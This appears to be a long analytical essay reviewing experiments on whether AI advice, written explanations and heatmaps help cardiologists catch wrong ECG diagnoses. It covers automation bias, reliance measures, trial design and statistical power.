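Readers in the AI-first arm saw the trace, the description and the AI's diagnosis together before giving an answer. They then saw the explanation and could revise their answer. This produced two diagnoses, both made with the AI's help. Readers in both arms also rated each explanation.

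A cardiologist can easily check the atrial fibrillation explanation against the trace. If P waves are present, the explanation has exposed a mistake. Another ECG came from a patient with a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Its explanation listed low voltages in the lateral leads, a vertical cardiac axis and slight ST elevation that wasn't significant. Each of these has other causes, so a reader could find all three on the trace of a patient without a pneumothorax.

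### Accuracy

The table gives the share of correct diagnoses, with 95% margins of error. The unaided figures come only from the human-first arm.

| Condition | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 45% ± 8 | 66% ± 5 |
| Human-first, after the AI's diagnosis | 63% ± 5 | 68% ± 5 |
| Human-first, after the explanation | 67% ± 5 | 69% ± 4 |
| AI-first, after the AI's diagnosis | 83% ± 3 | 82% ± 5 |
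| AI-first, after the explanation | 82% ± 3 | 82% ± 5 |

In the human-first arm, novices gained 18 points from the AI's diagnosis and experts gained 2. The experts were clearly better without advice (p = 0.009), but the two groups did not differ significantly with it. Both groups still finished slightly below the 70% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. The AI-first readers scored at least 12 points higher than the AI.

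The explanations changed accuracy much less. In the human-first arm, accuracy rose by 4 points for novices and 1 point for experts. In the AI-first arm, it fell by 1 point for novices and didn't change for experts. With 20 ECGs, each one counts for 5 points, so even the largest change is less than one ECG per reader.

Cabitza and colleagues found that the order of advice had a large and significant effect on accuracy (p < 0.001), with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.90. If one reader were picked at random from each arm, the AI-first reader would be more accurate about 95% of the time, ignoring ties. The effect of explanations was not significant (p = 0.081), but its rank-biserial correlation was 0.55, which they describe as medium to large. That label can mislead because, in a before-and-after comparison, this measure depends on how consistently readers change in one direction. Many readers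 who each get just one more ECG right can produce a high value.

### Why seeing the advice first helped

The order effect surprised the researchers, because earlier experiments with laypeople had led them to expect that advice shown at the start would bias the reader. They suggest two explanations for the opposite result. Doctors who have already written down a diagnosis may stick to it, even when the AI correctly disagrees. Or the AI's answer may replace the doctor's first hunch, leaving the doctor free to examine that answer more carefully. Cardiologists are also used to computer diagnoses.

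The first explanation fits the human-first results well. Since these readers ended up less accurate than the AI, they must have rejected some of its right answers.

The AI-first results are harder to explain. The AI's advice was right on 70% of the ECGs, and the readers were right on about 82%. Even if they accepted all the right advice, the other 12 points must come from the six ECGs with wrong advice, which were 30% of the total. So they overruled the AI and found the correct diagnosis on at least 40% of those six. The human-first readers were right on at most 38% of the same six before they saw any advice, as calculated in the next part. Wrong advice shouldn't leave doctors better off than no advice. Perhaps it prompted the AI-first readers to think harder, as Cabitza and colleagues suggest can happen. Or perhaps the AI-first group contained better readers, which nobody can check because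 they never gave an unaided diagnosis.

Despite the result, Cabitza and colleagues recommend using the human-first order when a hospital first introduces AI and repeating it at intervals. This order shows whether doctors are losing skill and how often the AI leads them to abandon a right answer.

### Explanations made readers follow the AI more

The researchers could measure reliance properly only in the human-first arm. They calculated relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance under other names. Relative self-reliance was significantly lower after the explanation than after the AI's diagnosis alone, meaning that readers who had started with the right diagnosis more often gave it up for the AI's wrong one. Relative AI reliance was significantly higher, meaning that readers who had started with a wrong diagnosis more often adopted the AI's right one. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that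 the explanations significantly increased the risk of automation bias. They show the ratios as points on a diagram and don't list the values.

An explanation that persuades readers without informing them can produce this pattern and still raise accuracy a little. Suppose the AI is right on a share $p$ of the ECGs, the unaided reader on a share $h$, and both of them on a share $a$. The AI is then right and the reader wrong on $p - a$ of the ECGs, and the reader is right and the AI wrong on $h - a$. If an explanation makes readers side with the AI in an extra fraction $x$ of both kinds of disagreement, the change in accuracy is

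$$x(p-a) - x(h-a) = x(p-h).$$

With $x$ = 16%, the formula predicts a gain of 4.0 points for the Siena novices (0.16 × (70 − 45)) and 0.6 points for the experts (0.16 × (70 − 66)). The actual gains were 4 points and 1 point, which is what we would expect if the explanations had not helped anyone tell right advice from wrong. This isn't proof, because other combinations would also fit the accuracy figures, but the small gain is no evidence that readers used the explanations to check the AI. The formula also implies that the same explanations would lower the accuracy of doctors who are better than the model.

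The self-reliance ratio, which matters most for catching errors, is based on few readings. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and put average unaided accuracy at 54%. It also reports that readers and the AI independently gave the same diagnosis 61% of the time. If both were right on a share $a$ of the ECGs, both were wrong on $a - 0.24$, so they agreed on at most $2a - 0.24$. For that to reach 0.61, $a$ must be at least 0.425. The reader was therefore right and the AI wrong on at most 0.115 of the ECGs (0.54 − 0.425). In an arm with 420 readings (21 readers times 20 ECGs), that is at most 48 readings, or about two per reader.

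Participants' diagnoses matched the AI's 61% of the time before they saw its advice and 78% afterwards. The AI was right on only 70% of the ECGs, so at least 8% of their final diagnoses matched a wrong one from the AI.

One other figure from the experiment is doubtful. Cabitza and colleagues write that the AI changed about 15% of diagnoses, and that just under half of these changes led to a mistake the reader would probably have avoided alone. But accuracy in the human-first arm rose by about 12 points, from 54% to 66%. If only 15% of readings changed, at most one or two in every 100 readings can have gone from right to wrong.

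### Trust and ratings

All readers rated their trust in AI systems for ECG reading at the start and end. Novices' trust rose significantly (p = 0.004), while experts' trust did not rise significantly (p = 0.407). Novices finished with more trust than experts (p = 0.009), although the two groups had not differed significantly at the start. Trust also rose significantly in the human-first arm but not in the AI-first arm. However, the two arms finished at about the same level, and the human-first readers may have started a little lower.

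Readers rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was. Cabitza and colleagues had told them that "appropriate" meant both relevant to the advice and "plausible and correct". The three ratings were closely correlated (0.80 to 0.86), so the researchers averaged them into a single score for perceived quality. Novices gave higher scores than experts.

Perceived quality correlated strongly with trust at the end (ρ = 0.71) but only weakly with trust at the start (ρ = 0.27, p = 0.086). This makes it less likely that enthusiasts for AI simply liked everything they saw, and Cabitza and colleagues take it as support for the idea that explanations influence trust. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the diagnoses, because every reader received both. They guess that explanations contributed a lot, since an AI that is right 70%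 of the time is not especially impressive. But the papers don't mention readers ever learning the correct diagnoses. If they didn't, they could judge the AI only by how plausible it seemed and how often it agreed with them.

The ratings of the faulty explanations bear most directly on error detection. The readers, who were cardiologists and cardiology residents, rated these explanations only slightly lower than the right ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.791, rank-biserial correlation 0.06). One of the three questions asked them whether the explanation was correct. The difference between explanations of right and wrong diagnoses was even smaller (0.03). An explanation can hardly warn a reader about a wrong diagnosis if the reader doesn't notice that the explanation itself is wrong. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that this failure could account for the white-box paradox.

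This result might not hold for simple ECGs, because the faulty explanations all belonged to ECGs of medium or high difficulty, where readers were less likely to know better. The averaged score could also have hidden a larger difference in the appropriateness ratings, although the three ratings were so closely correlated that this is unlikely.

The researchers also counted how often readers changed their diagnosis after the explanation. Readers who rated the explanations highly changed more often (ρ = 0.57). The correlation was clearer for changes from wrong to right (0.52) than for changes from right to wrong (0.39, p = 0.077). Readers also changed significantly more often when the AI's diagnosis was right than when it was wrong (p < 0.001). This is the experiment's best evidence that readers used some judgment, since if they had found right and wrong explanations equally persuasive, they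 would have changed just as often when the AI was wrong.

It isn't strong evidence, though. Readers could switch to the AI's diagnosis only if they had first disagreed with it, and in the human-first arm the AI was right and the reader wrong more often than the reverse. Readers therefore had more chances to switch to a right diagnosis than to a wrong one. The two reliance ratios correct for this, and they show that readers were also drawn towards wrong advice.

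Whether the explanation was right made no significant difference to how often readers changed their diagnosis. The journal version gives p = 0.791 and an effect size of 0.07, while the 2022 preprint by Cabitza and colleagues gave p = 0.126 and 0.33. The difference in ratings between right and faulty explanations was also larger in the preprint (0.15 instead of 0.06), though still not significant. The journal version doesn't explain these changes. Neither version shows that readers distinguished good explanations from bad ones, but the preprint's figures leave more room for the possibility that they did to some extent.

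### Limits of the design

The explanations were sentences, which should be easier to check than a heatmap because they name the finding. Cardiologists who miss a false statement about a trace might do no better with a misleading heatmap. But a fluent sentence written by a colleague may also be more persuasive than a heatmap. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

No network produced the advice; the researchers chose the diagnoses, and the cardiologist then wrote a reason for each. The explanations therefore couldn't expose a model's error, as a heatmap over muscle noise might. The experiment tests how doctors respond to plausible reasons, some of them false, but not whether a faithful explanation of a real model's mistake would make them more wary.

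Readers saw the explanation only after they had seen the AI's diagnosis and responded to it. This order separates the effect of the diagnosis from that of the explanation, which Cabitza and colleagues say no earlier study had done. But no group had a second chance to revise without an explanation. Some readers may have changed their minds just because they were asked again, and those changes would be counted as effects of the explanation. The order could also hide an effect, because doctors who have just confirmed a diagnosis may be reluctant to drop it a few seconds later. This could be why explanations had almost no effect in the AI-first arm. Commercial displays usually show the diagnosis and the explanation together, which the experiment did not test.

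The five correct cases at the start probably increased doctors' trust in the AI. Early experience with an accurate deployed model would usually do the same. But the AI's accuracy then dropped to 60%, which is lower than a hospital would accept. This might have had the opposite effect, making doctors who noticed more suspicious than they would be in practice.

The experiment was also small. In the human-first arm, 21 readers each saw six ECGs with wrong advice, and they started with the right diagnosis in fewer than half of those 126 readings. The tests of explanations could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Cabitza and colleagues call the work exploratory and say that the comparisons between novices and experts lacked statistical power. All the readers came from one medical school, and they knew their mistakes could not harm a patient.

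The scoring is also hard to assess. The human-first readers typed their first diagnosis in free text, and neither paper describes how the researchers decided whether it matched the reference. If they were strict about wording, readers who had seen the AI's phrasing would have had an advantage, making the AI's advice look more useful than it was. The researchers report 1,352 responses without defining a response. A complete set of diagnoses would number 2,180 (three per ECG from 21 readers and two per ECG from 23), so some readers may have skipped cases.

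### The 2025 comparison of protocols

In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza and colleagues used the Siena data for a different question: how to divide the work between doctors and AI. They drew on four medical experiments and compared five arrangements for ECGs and knee MRI, but only four for spinal X-rays and endoscopy, where no doctors saw the AI's advice from the start. For the ECGs, the accuracy of each was:

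| Arrangement | Accuracy on ECGs |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 54% |
| Doctor first, then the AI's advice | 66% |
| AI's advice from the start | 82% |
| AI alone | 70% |
| AI calls in a second doctor when it disagrees with the first | 63% (simulated) |

In the last arrangement, neither doctor sees the AI's advice. If the first doctor and the AI agree, their diagnosis stands. Otherwise, a second doctor reads the ECG and makes the final diagnosis. The researchers simulated this by drawing two readers at random from the recorded answers, without testing it with patients or new readers.

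This hidden arrangement was the most accurate in the other three experiments (knee MRI, spinal X-rays and endoscopy), where doctors were right about 77% of the time on their own. On the ECGs it did worse than the AI alone, probably because the Siena readers had low accuracy without help. When the AI disagreed with the first doctor, the second doctor was wrong almost half the time. Showing doctors the AI's advice from the start was best for ECGs but not for knee MRI. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no single arrangement suits every task.

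The researchers also offer a way to predict the best arrangement from the doctors' accuracy, the AI's accuracy and a score for how appropriately the doctors rely on the AI. For AI-first ECG reading, the method predicted 86%, and the observed figure was 82%. This supports the method less than it seems to. By definition, the reliance score includes changes in the doctors' confidence, which the Siena experiment did not record, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers got the ECG score of 0.84.

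The reanalysis treats the experiment as a comparison of order only, so it adds nothing about whether explanations helped. Campagner et al. (2026) propose another set of measures for AI's influence on decisions and apply it to MRI, ECG, X-ray and endoscopy studies that appear to be the same four. Several papers therefore rest on one group of 44 readers and 20 ECGs, so their agreement isn't replication.

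### Right advice with a misleading explanation

The white-box paradox has a reverse, in which a bad explanation leads someone to reject good advice. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, named this the XAI halo effect. In psychology, a halo effect occurs when one trait of a person affects how people judge their other traits. Here, a poor explanation makes people think less of the advice.

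The evidence comes from 22 master's students in artificial intelligence rather than from doctors. The researchers gave them 19 logic puzzles, with answers and explanations from an imitation of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of those came with a misleading explanation. In one puzzle, which asked for the odd word out, the right answer was "flowers" because the other words were names of flowers, but the explanation given was that they were colours.

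When the advice was right, students were significantly less accurate if the explanation was misleading (p < 0.001), and the drop was largest among the weakest students. But they were not significantly less confident (p = 0.086). This fits poorly with the term "halo effect", which Cabitza and colleagues define as users becoming wary of the advice, because wary people should be less sure of their answers. The researchers suggest that the students were satisfied with the explanation and didn't check the answer, which is closer to carelessness than to distrust. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) raises the further concern that such explanations may leave people worse at doing the task and reasoning about it on their own afterwards.

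The Siena data hint at the same problem in ECG reading. At least three of the 20 ECGs had a right diagnosis with a faulty explanation, since there were eight faulty explanations and six wrong diagnoses, and at least one wrong diagnosis had an explanation the researchers classed as correct. Of the four combinations of right and wrong diagnosis with right and faulty explanation, only a right diagnosis with a right explanation led to significantly more changes of diagnosis than the others. Cabitza and colleagues also report that changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one were especially linked to misleading explanations of right advice.

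The difficulty of the cases could account for some of this. None of the simple ECGs had a faulty explanation, so every ECG with right advice and a faulty explanation was one of the harder ones, which readers are more likely to get wrong anyway. To isolate the effect of a faulty explanation, researchers would need to show two groups of doctors the same ECG with the same right diagnosis and give only one group the faulty explanation.

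## ECG experiments that highlight parts of the trace

The Siena readers got written explanations, but most AI-ECG models that provide explanations do so by marking or colouring the trace. A group of psychologists and anaesthetists in Würzburg, Germany, has run two experiments with marked ECGs, and another team has registered a randomised trial with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The advice in both Würzburg experiments was always correct, so they show how marks affect attention and accuracy in that case, but not whether marks help physicians reject an error.

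### Marks without a diagnosis

Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me?*, asked 23 physicians at University Hospital Würzburg, with an average of about four years of experience, to diagnose nine ECGs from a teaching website. Each physician read three ECGs without help, three with coloured marks on the segments relevant to the diagnosis, and three with a written diagnosis. Every ECG appeared equally often in each condition. An experienced anaesthetist chose the ECGs and later scored the answers without knowing which condition they came from, giving half a point for a partly correct answer.

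The researchers told the physicians that the marks and diagnoses came from a very good but not perfect algorithm. No neural network was involved, and the researchers had adapted the diagnoses from those written by the hospital's ECG machine. An eye tracker recorded where the physicians looked.

| | Trace only | Marked segments | Stated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Viewing time spent on relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
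| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

The marks clearly changed where physicians looked, but it is unclear whether they improved the diagnoses. The 10-point gain over the unmarked trace could easily be due to chance (p = 0.678 after correction for multiple comparisons), and that p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 6 points worse to 25 points better. Each physician read only three ECGs per condition, and because of technical errors, accuracy data were available for only 21 of the 23 physicians. Looking longer at the relevant segments was not associated with better answers in any condition.

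The stated diagnosis, by contrast, raised accuracy significantly, by 24 points, but barely changed where physicians looked. If they had been checking the diagnosis against the trace, they might have spent longer on the segments that support it, so perhaps many accepted it without checking. But share of viewing time is an imprecise measure of checking, because a physician who knows what to look for may need only a glance. Some participants also said they made their own interpretation before considering the suggestion.

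Physicians who were given the diagnosis were only 80% accurate, although it was always correct. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some couldn't find the relevant segments and so doubted the diagnosis. If so, highlighting those segments and stating the diagnosis together might work better than either alone.

Fourteen of the 23 physicians preferred the stated diagnosis. Many complained that the marks were distracting and hard to ignore. They felt biased towards the marked segments or had trouble following their usual routine for reading an ECG. The marks also significantly lowered the physicians' feeling of autonomy compared with the bare trace (p = 0.008), while the stated diagnosis did not. Those who liked the marks said they could assess the trace quickly and more independently than with a diagnosis in view.

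These complaints matter for error detection because a network can highlight the wrong place. With marks, physicians spent 50% of their time on the rest of the trace, down from 69% without them. In this study, the rest of the trace held nothing they needed. If a network had marked a normal segment, the real abnormality would have been in the part they looked at less, and they would probably have found the mark just as hard to ignore. Grundgeiger and colleagues did not test this.

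The marks showed physicians where to look and left them to work out what was there. Because the marks never came with a diagnosis, they explained nothing, and physicians had no prediction to accept or reject. On a commercial display the marks accompany a diagnosis, so the white-box paradox could arise there.

### Marks added to a diagnosis

Grundgeiger (2026) and three colleagues then tested the combination in a preregistered experiment, presented at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. The figures below come from a summary on the website of OwnYourAI, a consultancy. The summary, *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, has the same title as the paper and repeats its abstract. It gives no margins of error, and its numbers are weaker evidence than the paper's own would be.

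Fifty-eight physicians, most of them early in their careers, each read ECGs under five conditions. In the two-stage conditions, they looked at the trace before the support appeared.

| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 57% | 85 s |
| Diagnosis, shown at once | 75% | 86 s |
| Diagnosis and marks, shown at once | 76% | 101 s |
| Diagnosis, two-stage | 70% | 57 s |
| Diagnosis and marks, two-stage | 78% | 65 s |

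This study comes closest to a controlled comparison of ECG advice with and without explanatory marks on the trace. The marks added 1 point when the support appeared at once and 8 points when it appeared in a second stage. The abstract describes support with marks as the most effective kind, a claim that seems to rest mainly on the two-stage result.

Without marks, physicians were 5 points less accurate when they looked at the trace first. With marks, the order made almost no difference, whereas in the Siena study the readers who saw the advice from the start did far better than the others. The result without marks would fit the suggestion from the Siena study that doctors who have formed their own view are slow to give it up, even when the advice is right. The marks may have helped physicians see why their first impression was wrong.

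Marks also added 15 seconds when shown at once and 8 seconds in the two-stage version. Readers may have spent the extra time checking the trace, or the marks may have distracted them. The two-stage conditions were the fastest, which is surprising given the extra step, and it is unclear from the summary whether the times include the first look.

Because the diagnosis was always right, physicians could err only by not accepting it or by accepting only part of it. The experiment therefore measured only under-reliance. Marks on the trace reduced under-reliance in the two-stage version, but they could have done so either by helping physicians verify the diagnosis or merely by making it more convincing.

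How the marks would affect physicians given wrong advice is unknown, and average accuracy could hide a large loss in those cases. If a model is right 90% of the time, an 8-point gain when its advice is right would offset a loss of up to 72 points when it is wrong. Even the 1-point gain would offset a 9-point loss.

The University of Würzburg group plans to fill this gap with a further study that would vary how reliable the support is and use more realistic cases. Its project description, *Clinician-AI Protocols*, offers the work to students as an internship or master's thesis, so results may take a while.

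### Real errors, but no unexplained advice

In an experiment in Kyoto, Shimoo, Senoo and colleagues (2024, *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*) asked 20 cardiologists whether each of 44 patients had been in atrial fibrillation for at least a year. This affects treatment because catheter ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop the arrhythmia, works less well when the arrhythmia has lasted a long time. The AI predictions, including the mistakes, came from a real model, a set of decision trees that combined ECG measurements with the patient's details and a heart ultrasound. It was right for 36 of the 44 patients (81.8%).

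The cardiologists answered once without the model and once with its prediction and SHAP values, which show how much each input contributed to the prediction. The only difference between the two groups of ten was that group B saw group A's results before starting, so that its members would know how often cardiologists get this wrong. Neither group saw the prediction without the SHAP values, so the experiment can't show what they added.

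It can show how often readers caught errors with an explanation in front of them. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.6% in group A and from 59.8% to 68.2% in group B, and both groups remained well below the model. Shimoo and colleagues also report how often the final answers differed from the model's, which was 17.3% of the time in group A and 20.9% in group B. Because the question has only two answers, anyone who overrules a wrong prediction is automatically right, and anyone who overrules a right one is automatically wrong. The readers' accuracy is therefore

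$$A = m - r + w,$$

where $m$ is the model's accuracy, $r$ is the share of all answers in which the reader overruled a right prediction, and $w$ is the share in which the reader overruled a wrong one. The share of answers that differ from the model's is $r + w$.

For group B, $r - w$ is 13.6 points and $r + w$ is 20.9, which makes $r$ about 17.3 and $w$ about 3.6. The cardiologists therefore overruled the model about as often when it was right (21%) as when it was wrong (20%). The same calculation for group A gives 17% and 20%. However, the paper's discussion section gives group A's disagreement as 24.3% instead of 17.3%, which would change these rates to 21% and 39%, a much better result. In either case, the eight patients with wrong predictions are too few to support firm conclusions.

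The cardiologists may not have known what a good explanation should look like. Eighteen of the 20 said that left atrial size was important for judging duration, making it their most common choice, but it was near the bottom of the model's list. The model relied most on heart rate. Readers who expected atrial size to matter could have found the explanations odd whether or not the prediction was right. Few doctors can judge duration from an ECG, so readers might also do better with a visible abnormality.

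Other recent ECG studies have tested AI advice without explanations, or explanations without measuring their effect on clinicians' decisions. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six cardiologists read 403 ECGs for disease of the heart muscle, first alone and then with the model's probability and diagnosis. Research on explanations has mostly collected opinions. Four cardiologists rated a language model's interpretations in *ECG-R1* (2026). In *ProtoSSL* (2026), people with clinical training judged explanations only for ECGs that the models had classified correctly. No ECG experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared clinicians' decisions with and without a language model's explanation.

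In *From signal to bedside*, a response to the Utrecht tests of heatmap methods, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) argue that the problem is only partly technical, and that researchers also have to make explanations useful for clinical decisions.

### The registered Grad-CAM trial

Bauer (2025) registered a trial, *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, that comes closest to testing whether highlighting parts of the trace helps clinicians catch wrong AI readings. Physicians and medical students first classify a set of ECGs as infarction or normal without help. The researchers then randomly assign them to read a second set with either the AI's probability of infarction alone or that probability plus Grad-CAM highlights. They plan to include about 50 participants per group.

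The design fixes several weaknesses of the earlier experiments. It uses predictions and heatmaps from a real model, which the registration describes as state-of-the-art. Both groups see the same kind of advice, so any difference between them beyond chance is due to the highlights. The unaided round measures each participant's skill, so the researchers can check that the groups are comparable and adjust for any differences in skill.

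Besides the diagnosis, it records whether participants decide to order further tests or consult a colleague, and how long each diagnosis takes. These decisions could reveal harm that diagnostic accuracy would miss, like the extra recommendations of revascularisation in the 2009 experiment with residents. A heatmap might also be useful without changing the diagnosis, for example if an odd one led a doctor to ask for a second opinion.

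One limitation is that the only options are infarction and normal. In an emergency department, many false alarms come from traces that are abnormal for other reasons. If the trial leaves these out, the model will probably make fewer and different errors than it would in practice.

The researchers planned to run the trial from 8 October to 10 December 2025. The registry entry, last updated that October, lists the trial as in development, with no results. The team does not appear to have published any since.

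### What "alignment with AI" measures

The trial has two primary outcomes, diagnostic accuracy and "alignment with AI advice". Participants estimate the probability of an infarction for each ECG, and alignment is how close their estimate is to the AI's.

Suppose the AI gives a 90% probability of infarction for two patients, and only one of them is having an infarction. A doctor would have estimated 40% for both, but the highlights lead the doctor to raise both estimates to 80%. Alignment with the AI improves equally in the two cases, with the gap falling from 50 points to 10. But the change corrects the doctor's diagnosis for the patient with the infarction and makes it wrong for the other.

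Averaging over many ECGs doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the AI is wrong on two of 20 ECGs. One set of heatmaps works as its developers hope, and doctors move 5 points closer to the AI on the 18 right predictions and 20 points further away on the two wrong ones. The average distance falls by 2.5 points ((18 × 5 − 2 × 20) / 20). Another set makes doctors trust the AI a bit more, and they move 2.5 points closer on every ECG. The average change is the same, although the first group of doctors has become better at spotting errors and the second has become worse.

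Accuracy, the other primary outcome, would help to tell these apart, but overall accuracy also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The false positive and false negative rates, both secondary outcomes, have the same weakness. A doctor's false negatives include infarctions that the AI missed, which may be over-reliance, and infarctions that the AI caught but the doctor dismissed, which is under-reliance.

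In the group that sees highlights, Bauer also plans to measure how many of the leads each participant selects are highlighted. A high overlap could mean that the heatmap matches the leads the doctor would have chosen without it, or that the doctor copied the heatmap. The researchers could get a baseline from the comparison group by computing heatmaps for its ECGs without showing them. If the overlap were much higher among participants who saw the highlights, the highlights must have influenced their choice of leads, though not necessarily for the better.

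The trial should still collect the data for a better analysis. The researchers will know the true diagnosis, the AI's prediction and the participant's answer for every ECG in the second round, so they can compare the two groups' accuracy on just the ECGs where the AI was wrong. Lower accuracy in the heatmap group would be direct evidence that highlights encourage over-reliance. However, the researchers could not calculate the reliance ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, because participants see new ECGs in the second round.

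### How many wrong predictions a trial needs

The public registration doesn't give the number of ECGs, the AI's error rate or the smallest effect the trial could detect. If each of 50 participants in a group read 20 ECGs with AI support, and the AI was wrong on 10% of them, each participant would see two wrong predictions. The group would make 100 decisions in which the AI's advice was wrong.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With $n$ decisions per group, the smallest difference that meets this standard is approximately

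$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{n}},$$

where $q$ is the average share of correct answers across the groups. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If half of the answers are correct, then $\delta = 2.8 \times \sqrt{0.5/100}$, or about 20 points. The trial would probably detect a fall from 60% to 40% in how often doctors catch the AI's errors, but it could easily miss a fall from 55% to 45%.

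Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many decisions:

| Difference to detect | Wrong-advice decisions per group | Participants per group, at two each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 50 |
| 10 points | 390 | 200 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 780 |

The gaps found so far are much smaller than 20 points. In one of the online experiments, people overrode wrong advice 2.3 points less often with written explanations than without. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 7,000 decisions per group. Effects on overall accuracy can be even smaller. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI advice and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added. Detecting the 0.8-point gain from heatmaps would take roughly 1,300 participants per group, each reading 20 cases.

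The trial would detect benefits more easily than harms. The same 50 participants make 900 decisions when the AI is right, and if they answer about 90% of these correctly, the trial can detect a difference of 4 percentage points. If a heatmap raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 points when the AI was wrong, probably only the gain would be statistically significant.

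The detectable difference is actually larger than 20 points, because the formula assumes independent decisions, and a participant who trusts the AI on one wrong prediction is more likely to trust it on the other. With a correlation of 0.2 between a participant's two decisions, the detectable difference rises to about 22 points. It is a worse problem if everyone reads the same 20 ECGs, because all 100 decisions then concern the same two errors. If one of them happens to have a strange heatmap, the trial will seem to show that heatmaps expose errors, and the result might not hold for two other errors. Giving each participant a different selection from a large pool would avoid this without requiring more participants.

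Researchers could also choose more ECGs that the model gets wrong. With ten errors among the 20 ECGs, each group would make 500 decisions on wrong advice, enough to detect a 9-point difference. The errors would still be natural, with their real heatmaps. But so many errors might make participants unusually careful, as in the earlier experiments with high error rates. Adding more readers would avoid that problem, but clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit. Longer sessions would also help, since 50 participants who each read 100 ECGs would see ten errors apiece at the realistic 10% error rate.

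## What clinicians say about ECG heatmaps

According to *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), only a minority of studies of ECG explanations involve cardiologists, and those mostly check whether the points a model highlights match the cardiologists' own reading. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) describes structured judgement by clinicians as largely absent from this research. Researchers who consult clinicians usually show them some explanations and ask what they think. Until the Grad-CAM trial's results are published, these opinions are some of the only evidence on how clinicians react to heatmaps from a real ECG network.

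### Ratings of heart attack heatmaps

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (2024), Riek, Gokhale and colleagues chose 100 prehospital ECGs from patients with chest pain and computed heatmaps from a network that detects occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI). Three clinicians first judged how likely an OMI was from each ECG without its heatmap. They then saw the heatmap and rated its clinical relevance and helpfulness from −3 to +3, along with their confidence in the model's prediction.

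Clinicians rated the heatmaps 0.96 for relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness, which Riek and colleagues call slightly relevant and slightly helpful. The clinicians rated their confidence in the model's predictions higher, at 1.71, so they probably had some reason other than the heatmaps to believe the model. They had just read each trace themselves, about as accurately as the model (AUROC 0.855 against 0.872), and perhaps they were confident because it often agreed with them.

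Because the clinicians gave their diagnoses before they saw the heatmaps, the study can't show whether the heatmaps would have changed any. It did include wrong predictions, though. The model's F1 score, which combines detected infarctions ($TP$), false alarms ($FP$) and missed infarctions ($FN$), was 0.747:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = 0.747 \quad\Rightarrow\quad FP + FN \approx 0.68\,TP$$

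The model therefore made about two errors for every three infarctions it detected. Riek and colleagues report average ratings over all the ECGs. If they averaged the ratings separately for right and wrong predictions, they could check whether the heatmaps looked less sensible when the model was wrong.

The clinicians also noticed that the heatmaps often emphasised leads I and aVL, which view the heart from the left, even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Colour there could sometimes be reasonable, because an infarction in the lower wall of the heart often produces opposite changes in aVL. But Riek and colleagues partly attributed the mismatch to network layers that combine the twelve leads, after which colour on one lead may reflect evidence from another.

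A heatmap is less useful as a warning if it highlights leads I and aVL on many traces, including traces the model reads correctly. A cardiologist who treats the odd colouring as a sign of error will reject many correct predictions, while one who learns to ignore it may also ignore it when the model has relied on the wrong part of the trace.

### What a high rating can hide

Clinicians can give a higher average rating to a heatmap that never exposes a model's errors than to one that always does. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 ECGs, and clinicians rate two kinds of heatmap on the scale that Riek and colleagues used. The first kind colours a sensible part of the trace when the model is right, which clinicians rate +2, and an irrelevant part when the model is wrong, which they rate −2. Its average is +1.6. The second kind colours the ST segment on every trace, and clinicians always rate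 it +1.8, although it can't expose any of the ten errors.

Rating heatmaps on clinical relevance therefore penalises those that would help a clinician catch a mistake. Doctors do seem to judge explanations by their clinical relevance. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), domain experts based their trust on whether an explanation matched their own understanding, while laypeople tended to base theirs on how faithful it was to the model. One participant wanted to know "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". A model that looks at the right part of an ECG and misreads it would pass that test. In Cabitza and colleagues' Siena experiment, readers who rated the explanations highly also ended up trusting AI more, yet readers rated faulty explanations about as highly as correct ones.

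Ratings are more informative when researchers separate them by whether the model was right. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), a study outside cardiology, separated them this way. Participants were fairly confident in correct predictions with or without an explanation. When the model was wrong, their confidence in it tended to rise with the amount of explanation, and they were more willing to accept its answer.

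The wording of the questions can also bias the answers. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects items used to measure trust, including "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". A doctor who trusts the system because it is usually right has no good way to answer this. The review also lists a behavioural measure of how people's trust changed over time depending on the AI's errors, which is much closer to what a hospital needs to know.

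Poor ratings are more informative than good ones. A clinician who can't make sense of a heatmap can't use it to check the model, so a low rating is evidence against relying on the heatmap as a safeguard. Clinicians may give a high rating because they understand the model or only because they like the picture. Their comments can also reveal specific faults, like the emphasis on leads I and aVL, which developers would not find by measuring the model's accuracy.

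### Predictions that clinicians can't check

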